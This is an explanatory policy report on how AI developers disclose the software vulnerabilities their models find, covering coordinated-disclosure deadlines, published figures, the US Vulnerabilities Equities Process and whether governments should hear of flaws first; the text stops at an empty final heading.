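# Should AI developers withhold, delay or give governments first sight of the software vulnerabilities they find?

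## Software flaws, AI bug-finding and the choices a developer has

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not allow, such as read private files or take control of a server. The company responsible for a program is its vendor. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, has maintainers instead, many of them volunteers. Vendors and maintainers remove a vulnerability by writing a patch, a correction that users install. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor or maintainer does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

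Finding a serious vulnerability used to take a skilled person weeks. In 2026 AI developers, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, began finding thousands of them, many in other people's software. Each one could help a maintainer fix the program or an attacker break into it, so the AI developer has to decide whom to tell, in what order and when.

### From discovery to an installed patch

wolfSSL is an open-source library for encrypting connections, a stock of ready-made code that other programs build in. Billions of devices use it. In the first half of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a flaw in the way wolfSSL checks certificates, the digital documents by which a website proves its identity. The model also built an exploit. With it, as Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), an attacker could have run a fake bank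 or email site that looked legitimate to its visitors.

Every such finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model has found but nobody has checked. Anthropic sends some candidates to six outside security firms, which reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. It sends others straight to the maintainers, some of whom have asked for unchecked findings. Either way the report is private. The maintainer confirms the problem, writes a patch and releases a new version, often with a public notice. The standard notice is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in an international catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194, and the maintainers had patched it by late May.

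At that point most users were probably still exposed. A manufacturer that has built wolfSSL into a router must test the corrected version and send it to the routers, and some owners never update. Anyone can also compare the patched code with the old code and work out what was wrong. Anthropic therefore held back its full technical analysis of the wolfSSL flaw for some weeks after the fix.

Before it notifies the maintainer, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash of the finding, a short string computed from its details. Nobody can reconstruct the finding from the hash, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match it. After it has sent the private report, Anthropic adds the report's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It keeps the name of the affected project secret until the disclosure period ends.

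The security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large number of websites. A second firm, Wiz, found it independently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a post of October 2026, PHP's maintainers led the repair, while Wiz, Cloudflare (which filters traffic for many websites) and others helped to prepare protections before the public announcement. More people therefore knew of the flaw in advance than in a two-party report, but some defences could be ready on the day it was announced. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since turned the experience into a five-stage plan for AI-found flaws, under which the maintainers decide who learns first.

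### Private reports with a deadline

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the software's vendor or maintainer, then publishing it after a fix or a deadline. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* explains that the private period gives the software's makers time to verify and fix the flaw, and gives users time to update, before the details are public.

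Private reports come with a deadline because a vendor without one can put off a repair for years. Its customers do not know about the flaw, so they cannot press for a repair or protect their systems in the meantime. Finders customarily allow 90 days, as Tech Brew noted when the deadline for the first wave of AI-found flaws was approaching.

Anthropic will soon allow much less. For flaws that it reports from January 1, 2027, it has cut the period to 30 days where the severity is high or critical and to 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the details:

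- A vendor who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.
- If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the time runs out.
- Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users can install the fix.

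Anthropic gave its reasons in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 90-day custom was based on the assumptions that fixes would be made at human speed and that a second party was unlikely to find the same flaw. Models now help to write fixes, and Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery, in which someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows about. The announcement gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor if a flaw is in critical infrastructure or if fixing it requires a change to a shared technical standard. The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

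### How AI changed the scale

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest public model in early 2026, found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. On April 7 the company announced Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks of use, across every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

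Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners that would get the model: Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose operating systems and browsers most people use; the Linux Foundation; Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All were to use it for defence, on their own code and on open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's existing terms barred firms controlled from China and Russia, and that independent researchers who earn rewards by reporting flaws to vendors also got no access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries,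 including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Within about a month of the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

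Anthropic keeps a separate public count for its own scans of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of May 22, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 patches. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May.

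The largest of these numbers is the least certain, because nobody has checked most of the candidates. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but that share includes bugs that were already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. The rate may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic puts the findings that look most serious first. Results are worse where no human checks the output. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner. VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of all those published this year, and counted only 217 findings marked as fixed. Anthropic also counts fixes that maintainers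 shipped without a public notice, which may explain part of the gap between the two companies' figures.

Anthropic says that it and its security firms have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet had the staff to report. A developer can therefore accumulate knowledge of unpatched flaws without deciding to withhold them.

OpenAI's figures come from separate projects and are not a running total. In March, its scanning tool Codex Security flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities in 30 days, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits*. In June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced a program with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings and help maintainers write patches. The newest count, from November, is of 948 distinct flaws that an unreleased OpenAI model found in a single scan of the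 Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. For each flaw, the model built a working exploit that gave full control of the machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. People were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

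There seems to be no comparable public total for Google. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) summarizes an analysis the company published in September. The analysis found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance (remote code execution).

### What a developer can do with a flaw

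The table sets out the main choices for a developer that has confirmed a serious flaw in someone else's software. Delay has two rows because delaying the report has quite different effects from delaying the technical details.

| Choice | Who knows of the flaw | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the vendor at once | The developer and the vendor or maintainer | All users, until a patch exists and they install it |
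| Delay the report | The developer alone, until the date it has set | All users, for the length of the delay and then for as long as patching takes |
| Report at once, delay the technical details | The developer and the vendor; after the patch, also anyone who works the flaw out from the new code | All users until a patch exists, then those who have not installed it, though attackers have less to go on |
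| Withhold | The developer alone | All users, with no end date |
| Tell a defensive agency | The developer, the agency and anyone the agency warns | All users until the vendor hears of the flaw and they install its patch; those whom the agency warns may be able to protect themselves sooner |
| Tell an intelligence agency | The developer and the agency; the vendor only if one of them passes the flaw on | All users, including those in the agency's own country, for as long as the vendor does not know |

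The middle column leaves out anyone who finds the flaw independently or learns of it by stealing the information from someone who knows. People disagree about how many there are, and much of the case for or against the option in each row depends on that number.

A developer can combine some of these choices. It can tell a government body before the vendor, on the same day or instead of the vendor, and these options affect users very differently. In the United States, the government body might be a defensive one, either the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, or Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities that launched in July 2026. It might instead be an intelligence agency, which might want the flaw for spying or sabotage. The US government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to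 decide whether to disclose a zero-day it holds or keep it for its own operations.

### Withholding a flaw and withholding a model

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, it withheld a tool for finding flaws but was still reporting the flaws themselves to maintainers. Press coverage and commentary often conflate restricting a model with disclosing flaws. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, for instance, Bruce Schneier and David Lie described the restricted release as "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure" that security researchers had long urged. Responsible disclosure is an older name for the coordinated reporting of flaws, which a developer can do whether or not it sells the model.

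A later case shows that a developer can decide separately whether to release a model and whether to publish the flaws it finds. In October Anthropic published details of five attack chains, sequences of flaws that an attacker uses one after another, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model found them. A company could instead sell a model to everyone but withhold the flaws that the model found in testing.

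Access to the model also followed its own timetable. In August Anthropic offered the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, to a wider group of customers through a security product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

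The two decisions affect each other. The first Glasswing terms gave partners access to the model on condition that they kept their findings about flaws inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this condition in May, and that partners may now share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

Before the April launch, Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on the risks and benefits of Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Telling an agency what a model can do is different from giving it a list of unpatched flaws, but an agency that has the model can make its own list. Tech Brew named the Pentagon as a member of Glasswing, and a military body with that access could search for zero-days even if no developer chose to report any to it.

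## How the US government decides which flaws to keep

Intelligence agencies had to decide whether to report flaws long before AI developers did. An agency that finds a zero-day in a phone's operating system can use it to read a terrorist suspect's messages, or it can tell the phone's maker, who will repair every phone that runs the system, including the suspect's. Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It is the nearest precedent for the choice AI developers now face, although some parts of it fit a company badly.

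### From a secret policy to a public charter

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) took effect on February 16, 2010. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, a classified document released with redactions in 2015, applied the process to flaws that the government or its contractors discovered and to flaws that private companies or foreign allies disclosed to the government. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests each agency has at stake.

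Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that most agencies ignored the policy for the first three years. Only the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was reviewing the flaws it held. It did so internally, and its decisions did not reach the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

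The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Researchers found it in 2014, two years after it entered the code. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for most of that time and had used it for spying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this. It said the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, which was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities" unless there was a clear security or law enforcement need.

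Later that month Daniel published a statement on the White House website with nine questions he wanted agencies to answer before keeping a flaw. Anyone who finds a flaw could ask several of them, including how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. Others apply only to a government, such as how badly it needs the intelligence and whether it could get the same information another way. Daniel also asked whether an agency could use a flaw for a short time and then disclose it. He thought a huge stockpile would leave Americans unprotected, but he did not want the government to give up zero-days altogether.

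The Trump administration published a full charter on November 15, 2017, along with a White House statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern that the government was hoarding exploits, after the government lost control of hacking tools that attackers then used around the world.

### How a flaw goes through the process

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) presumes that agencies will disclose the flaws they discover unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. An agency that wants to keep a flaw must therefore make the case for doing so.

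A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter's annex, a flaw counts as publicly known as soon as the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. Some weaknesses don't qualify, such as bad configuration by a device's owner or a design that includes no security features.

Suppose the FBI finds a qualifying flaw in the software of a popular router. It sends the executive secretariat, which the NSA runs, a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with a stake in the decision has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, its experts meet the FBI's within seven business days to try to resolve the disagreement.

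Cases that agencies cannot settle go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Its members come from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, take part through the Defense Department. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

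The NSA's role as secretariat looks awkward, because it is probably the agency with the most to gain from keeping flaws. Under the charter, the secretariat circulates submissions and keeps records but has no extra vote. The NSA also has staff who work on defence, and it does disclose serious flaws. In January 2020 it announced that it had reported a critical flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft. Attackers could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic and to disguise malicious software as Microsoft's own, according to *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021).

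The annex sorts the questions for the agencies into four groups:

- **Defence.** How widely do people use the product, how severe is the flaw, and how likely are attackers to find it? Will the vendor issue a patch, and will enough users install it to make up for what attackers learn from it?
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** What can agencies do with the flaw, against which targets, and do they have another way to do it? Would disclosure reveal how an agency works?
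- **Commerce.** If it came out that the government had known of the flaw, how would that affect its relations with industry?
- **International partnerships.** How would the same revelation affect its relations with other countries?

The ACLU, a civil liberties organization that has criticized government hacking, praised the list for covering more than the concerns of police and intelligence agencies. But the charter doesn't assign weights to the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for such judgments. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of code, but it finds it very hard to learn how many other companies have built it into medical devices or cash machines. Moussouris doubts that the government can do better.

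If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible, and is supposed to follow up on the repair. Short of full disclosure, the board can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn selected organizations, or give advice on protection without revealing the flaw. If the board keeps the flaw, it must reconsider every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or can no longer be exploited. Evidence that criminals or a foreign power are exploiting a kept flaw triggers a faster review, with a decision due within one business day.

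Some flaws are exempt from this review. A flaw could be exempt because the agency chose to sign a non-disclosure agreement when buying it from a broker. A seller will want such an agreement if it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. A flaw could also be exempt because a foreign government shared it on condition that it stays secret. The charter also exempts flaws connected with certain sensitive operations, and a classified annex defines the categories. The agency reports each exempt flaw to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many each agency has.

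### The numbers that the government publishes

Officials have said for years that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through review, but for more than a decade there was no public total, without which the percentage means little. The first figures appeared in ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden published around the start of 2025. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and agencies had submitted the other 10 in earlier years.

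ODNI did not report how many flaws the agencies kept. If the 90% rate held in 2023, the 39 disclosures would imply about four decisions to keep a flaw that year. That figure is a weak basis for estimating the stockpile because it leaves out exempt flaws and flaws kept from earlier years. The ten older flaws show that the stockpile held at least ten at the start of the year. They also show that the yearly review sometimes changes the result, though not why. Moussouris inferred that at each earlier review the board must have found that the risk from these flaws had not risen enough to justify giving up their use.

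ODNI also did not say how many of the 39 flaws vendors had patched. Congress requires that number, but ODNI said it is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is hard to reconcile with the charter, under which the agency that discloses a flaw should check what the vendor does about it. Without the number, nobody outside the government can tell how much the disclosures have improved security.

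The same law requires public appendices going back to 2018, but in early 2025 Zero Day found that ODNI had released only the one for 2023. The congressional intelligence committees get a more detailed classified report, which includes how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review. An aide to Wyden said even this is not enough for proper oversight. The public does not know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions result from an appeal. In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, Kenway and Garcia (2021) had already concluded that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust.

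These gaps matter for anyone who wants to copy the VEP. Its presumption in favor of disclosure sounds good, but there is too little published evidence to show whether agencies follow it.

### How far the analogy holds

Under the VEP, an agency that keeps a flaw gives up some public safety in return for a way into a target's computer. An AI developer has no such target. The main US law against hacking makes it a crime to break into other people's computers, with an exception for the authorized work of intelligence and law enforcement agencies. A company can lawfully build an exploit and test it on its own machines, but it cannot use one to spy. The charter's second group of questions, the only one that can supply an "overriding interest" in keeping a flaw, therefore does not apply to a company acting alone. A developer that applied the charter honestly to itself would disclose almost everything.

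One argument for silence, from the defensive group, applies to companies as well as agencies. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so if few users install it, it might do more harm than good. But this is usually an argument about when to publish details, or about preparing defences before the patch comes out. It supports not telling the vendor only in the unusual case where no repair is likely to reach users.

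A company could also decide on its own to withhold a flaw in the national interest, because an agency might want to use it. But it would be guessing at the flaw's value, since agencies don't tell software companies which foreign systems they want to enter or whether they already have another way in. The developer may have a better idea than an agency of how easily someone with a similar model could find the flaw, because it knows how much computing time its own model needed.

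US agencies and AI developers also answer to different people. A US agency works for the American public, and the charter covers harm to other countries mainly as a risk to diplomatic relations. Anthropic and OpenAI have customers around the world, and Project Glasswing has partners in many countries. If Anthropic kept quiet about a flaw in software that those partners run, it would leave them exposed for the benefit of one government.

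AI developers also have a financial conflict of interest. They sell security products, and a developer that knew of an unpatched flaw could increase sales by protecting its paying customers while everyone else stayed exposed. An intelligence agency has a conflict too, because it wants tools for its own operations. The VEP addresses this by making the agency argue its case before the Commerce Department, the Treasury and others with different interests. When Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that the process harms American intelligence, Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that the process exists to take account of more than intelligence. Nobody inside an AI company represents those other interests unless the company invites outsiders in.

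The agencies report to Congress, while a developer has no equivalent duty for the flaws it finds. But Anthropic voluntarily publishes more than the government does, although it could stop. Its dashboard includes a count of patches, which ODNI could not supply. Outsiders still have trouble following individual cases. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, calculated from Anthropic's totals in late summer that at most one in five of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a public identifier.

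The VEP's procedure suits AI developers better than its criteria do. A developer that wanted to delay a report could start by presuming that it should disclose the flaw, write down its reason for delay, have people with different interests review that reason, and set a date to reconsider. It would need to reconsider sooner than the VEP requires, because the VEP allows a year between reviews of a kept flaw, while Anthropic's new policy gives vendors 30 days to fix a serious one.

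### When a company hands a flaw to the government

A developer might give its findings to an agency and leave the decision to the VEP. Whether the VEP would apply depends mostly on whether the vendor already knows about the flaws.

If the developer tells the vendor first, or tells the vendor and the government at the same time, the flaw is "publicly known" under the charter's definition and does not qualify for VEP review. The vendor is already working on it, so the government no longer has to decide whether to disclose it. But users stay exposed until they install a patch, and during that time an agency could use the flaw without the board discussing it, though other laws and internal rules would still apply to the operation.

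This gap was small when vendors heard of a few flaws at a time. By early November, Anthropic had told maintainers about more than 4,400 flaws that, as far as it knew, were still unfixed. An agency with that list would have many usable flaws, and the VEP covers none of them. Under the OpenAI plan that Zorz described, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, so they have some control over whether an agency gets such a list, but not over what a government finds for itself.

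If the developer tells the government about a flaw before telling the vendor, the VEP should apply. The 2010 policy expressly included flaws that the private sector disclosed to the government. The 2017 charter is a little less clear. It covers cases where the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which would include a tip from a company, but its presumption for disclosure refers to flaws that the government itself discovered. The more natural reading is that a flaw reported by a company goes through the same review, since the charter's purpose would make little sense otherwise. The VEP more clearly applies when an agency finds a flaw by running a company's model on the agency's own computers, because the government is then the discoverer.

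The review takes time even when it ends in disclosure. If one agency objects and the experts settle the dispute, the four steps can take up to one, five, seven and seven business days, or four weeks in all. A case that goes to the board could take longer. Four weeks is nearly all the time in which Anthropic will expect a vendor to fix a serious flaw. But the charter does not bind Anthropic. Unless the company has agreed to keep silent, it can tell the vendor at any point during the review, which would leave the government with no decision to make.

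Users are least safe when a developer gives the government a flaw under an agreement to keep it secret. Flaws covered by a non-disclosure agreement or a partner's restrictions are exempt from review, so an agency could keep one without the board considering the case for disclosure. A developer that wants a review should place no conditions on disclosure, or set only a deadline for telling the vendor.

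*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that the White House created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse under an executive order on AI and security. The departments of Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense run it jointly, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank. All three sit on the VEP's review board, and Defense includes the NSA. A flaw that reaches Gold Eagle before it reaches the vendor would seem to meet the charter's test for review, unlike one the vendor already knows about.

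### Proposals to change the process

Critics wanted to change the VEP well before AI models began to find flaws in large numbers. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, lists several of their demands: name the bodies that assess flaws, give the private sector a seat, agree on standards for assessment, keep flaws for less time and review them more often. It expects pressure on the United States to grow as other countries publish their own procedures. A private-sector seat would create problems because software companies would vote on flaws in their own or their competitors' products and would see some of the government's most closely held secrets.

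Congress has written only the VEP's reporting duties into law, so a president can change the rest as long as the administration informs the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has also worked on cybersecurity strategy at CISA, told Zero Day in early 2025 that the Trump administration might decide the government was disclosing too much. The default could then switch from disclosing flaws to keeping them unless there was a reason to disclose.

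In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argue that the coming "AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities" demands changes to the way the United States retains flaws for offensive operations. They accept such operations, which they say most governments conduct to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. They also point out that the wish to disclose came from inside the NSA as well as outside, because the agency's own hackers considered some of the flaws they found so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor.

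By November, Anthropic alone had reported about 130 times as many flaws as the whole US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. Most of Anthropic's findings would be useless to a spy, so the board would not need to debate each one. But the current process gives ten bodies five business days to consider a single flaw, and the board meets once a month to settle disputes. That process could handle only a small part of what an agency with a strong model might find. FDD concludes that the federal government can keep pace only if its agencies set priorities together.

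AI could also change the answers to the charter's questions. If many parties can find the same flaw, keeping it is more dangerous and it will probably be useful for less time. An agency that can easily find another flaw also loses less by disclosing one. Both points favour disclosure. But an agency that expects each flaw to stay useful for only a few months may want to keep many more in reserve, and easier discovery would let it do so.

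Two months earlier, Healey (2026) had given another reason for caution in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. Healey expects that in the near term AI may bring back the conditions of the early 2000s, when flaws in widely used software caused most incidents and stealthy break-ins mattered less. In January 2003 SQL Slammer, a worm that spread by itself through one such flaw, disrupted the internet worldwide. The investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off for a week while it patched its machines. If Healey is right, the riskiest flaws to keep will be those in the most common software, which also give an agency access to the most targets.

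## The case for telling the software's maker first, every time

Programmers build SQLite, a small database program, into phones, browsers and many apps. In 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite. Google said the flaw was "only known to threat actors", according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google could have fixed its own copies and kept quiet, or told a government agency, which could have warned some of the people who rely on SQLite. Everyone else would have stayed exposed, because only SQLite's maintainers could correct the version that everybody copies.

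Anyone may write a patch for open-source software, and Anthropic often sends one with its report. But a patch protects few people until the maintainers put it into an official release. Companies that build the software into their own products must then pass the fix on, as Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero points out. Neither step can start until the maintainers know about the flaw, so if a finder spends two weeks consulting someone else first, every user waits about two weeks longer.

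Software makers usually act when told about a flaw. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws with a deadline attached, and makers had fixed 95.5% of them before the deadline, according to the team's regularly updated FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019). The deadline seems to matter. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had told makers first and let them choose the timetable, and many fixes took over six months while some never came.

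Anthropic's results are much worse, with patches for only about 12% of the flaws it has reported. Many of its reports are recent, and many of the maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic also sent more than twice as many reports in a few months as Project Zero sent in its first eleven years. So the maker must be told before a flaw can be fixed for everyone, but telling the maker is often not enough. This is still a weak argument for telling somebody else first, because giving a government agency early notice doesn't give an overworked maintainer any more time unless the agency also sends engineers.

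### Why a fixed rule

Supporters of a fixed rule argue that if developers decide case by case, other people will try to influence their decisions. A large customer might ask for early warning, or an official might ask for a month to use the flaw. Developers that sell to governments, or expect governments to regulate them, have reasons to agree. An official can also say that the reasons for a request are secret, which makes them hard to dispute. A developer that refuses every such request doesn't have to judge those reasons.

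Google's Project Zero already tells the software's maker first. Companies that run affected software sometimes ask to see its reports early, but it declines by default because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It normally gives Google's own product teams no advance notice of flaws in other companies' software, although it admits to a "temptation" to do so and says the policy can create awkwardness at work.

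AI has added a practical reason to follow the same rule every time. Silvanovich (2026) reported in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Negotiating with vendors over individual cases, such as whether a repair counts as a fix, was "quickly becoming unmanageable". So in November the team removed most special cases from its publication rules, partly so that it and the vendors could automate the process. It also decided not to set deadlines by severity, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

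Silvanovich was writing about when to publish, since Project Zero already told vendors immediately. But deciding whom to tell would take at least as much work as deciding when to publish. Anthropic has reported more than 5,000 flaws, and if one committee discussed each for just an hour, it would need about two and a half years of full-time work.

### Whether makers trust the finder

A software maker has to believe a report before acting on it. When Anthropic began looking for flaws in Firefox, its researchers checked the first one by hand and sent it to Mozilla with a proposed patch. Meanwhile, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic says that after Mozilla had talked to the researchers and seen a few more checked reports, it encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each finding.

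Makers can also close a reporting channel to everyone, including people who send valid reports. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward program for open-source software, because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

Both cases concern the accuracy of reports, not whom else the finder told. Supporters of the fixed rule also argue that makers would stop cooperating with a developer that reported some flaws to an intelligence agency first. This seems plausible, especially for makers outside the agency's own country. A maker that works closely with a finder reveals which repairs are unfinished and how its product works inside, and it would probably reveal less if it thought the finder might pass this on to an intelligence agency.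 But there is little direct evidence that makers would stop cooperating, and a maintainer with no other source of good reports might keep accepting them.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish rules for handling flaws they find in other people's software. The table compares Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Google's company-wide policy.

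| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who hears first** | "We aim to notify vendors and maintainers of vulnerabilities as soon as possible" | "Initial disclosures are private", generally through the vendor's or maintainer's own reporting channel | "We notify vendors of vulnerabilities immediately" |
| **Outside coordinator** | If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days (30 days for reports sent before 2027) | Possible without the vendor's consent, at no set time | No mention |
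| **Governments** | No mention | Names CISA and refers to other bodies "within and outside the United States" | No mention |
| **Room for exceptions** | May adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances" | May "change or deviate from this policy" | May move deadlines in "extreme circumstances" |

OpenAI keeps the most discretion. It may give information about a flaw to third parties "in addition to, or instead of, the vendor or open source maintainer" and says only that this may happen "in certain circumstances", which it does not define. The third parties it lists are bodies whose job is to receive and pass on vulnerability information. This describes a defensive agency much better than an intelligence agency, but they are only examples. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product and, if so, brings in its own teams, while Project Zero withholds its reports from Google's teams.

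In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI justified this flexibility by saying it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need longer collaboration with maintainers. This supports flexible dates, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI might leave the maintainer out. OpenAI's newer plan for AI-found flaws, under which maintainers decide who learns first, is closer to a vendor-first rule. OpenAI would make its position clearer by removing the words "instead of" from the older policy.

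Anthropic's wording is tighter, but the company promises only to "aim" at prompt notice. It can depart from its timetable for a "compelling security-related reason", but as written, this exception covers publication, not telling the maker. Anthropic therefore neither expressly reserves a right to tell a government first nor rules it out. It also does not name the outside coordinator. This could be CISA, a US agency that offers the service, but CISA would hear about a flaw only after Anthropic had tried the maintainer.

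The policy covers only vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself finds, in open-source software and in closed-source software it has permission to test. It does not cover the Glasswing partners, who can go to regulators at their own discretion if they follow responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz. Anthropic's outside security firms also see many findings before the maintainer does.

Google's company-wide policy makes the plainest promise, to treat all vendors "strictly equally". Project Zero adds that reports should go "directly to the vendor or open source project" responsible for the fix. For Big Sleep, Google's *A summer of security* refers to an "industry-standard disclosure process" and a public list of disclosed flaws. Big Sleep also joined a trial that Willis announced in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the vendor or project,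 the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The vendor can therefore publicly confirm that it received the report, and companies that depend on the product know to expect a fix.

None of the three companies promises to tell the maker about a flaw before it tells any government. Project Zero comes closest, because by default it refuses to give third parties early details of flaws. To commit to the vendor-first rule, a developer would need to add one sentence to its policy, saying that it will send the maker details of a flaw before giving them to anyone else outside the company and its contractors.

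### What happened when makers got the model

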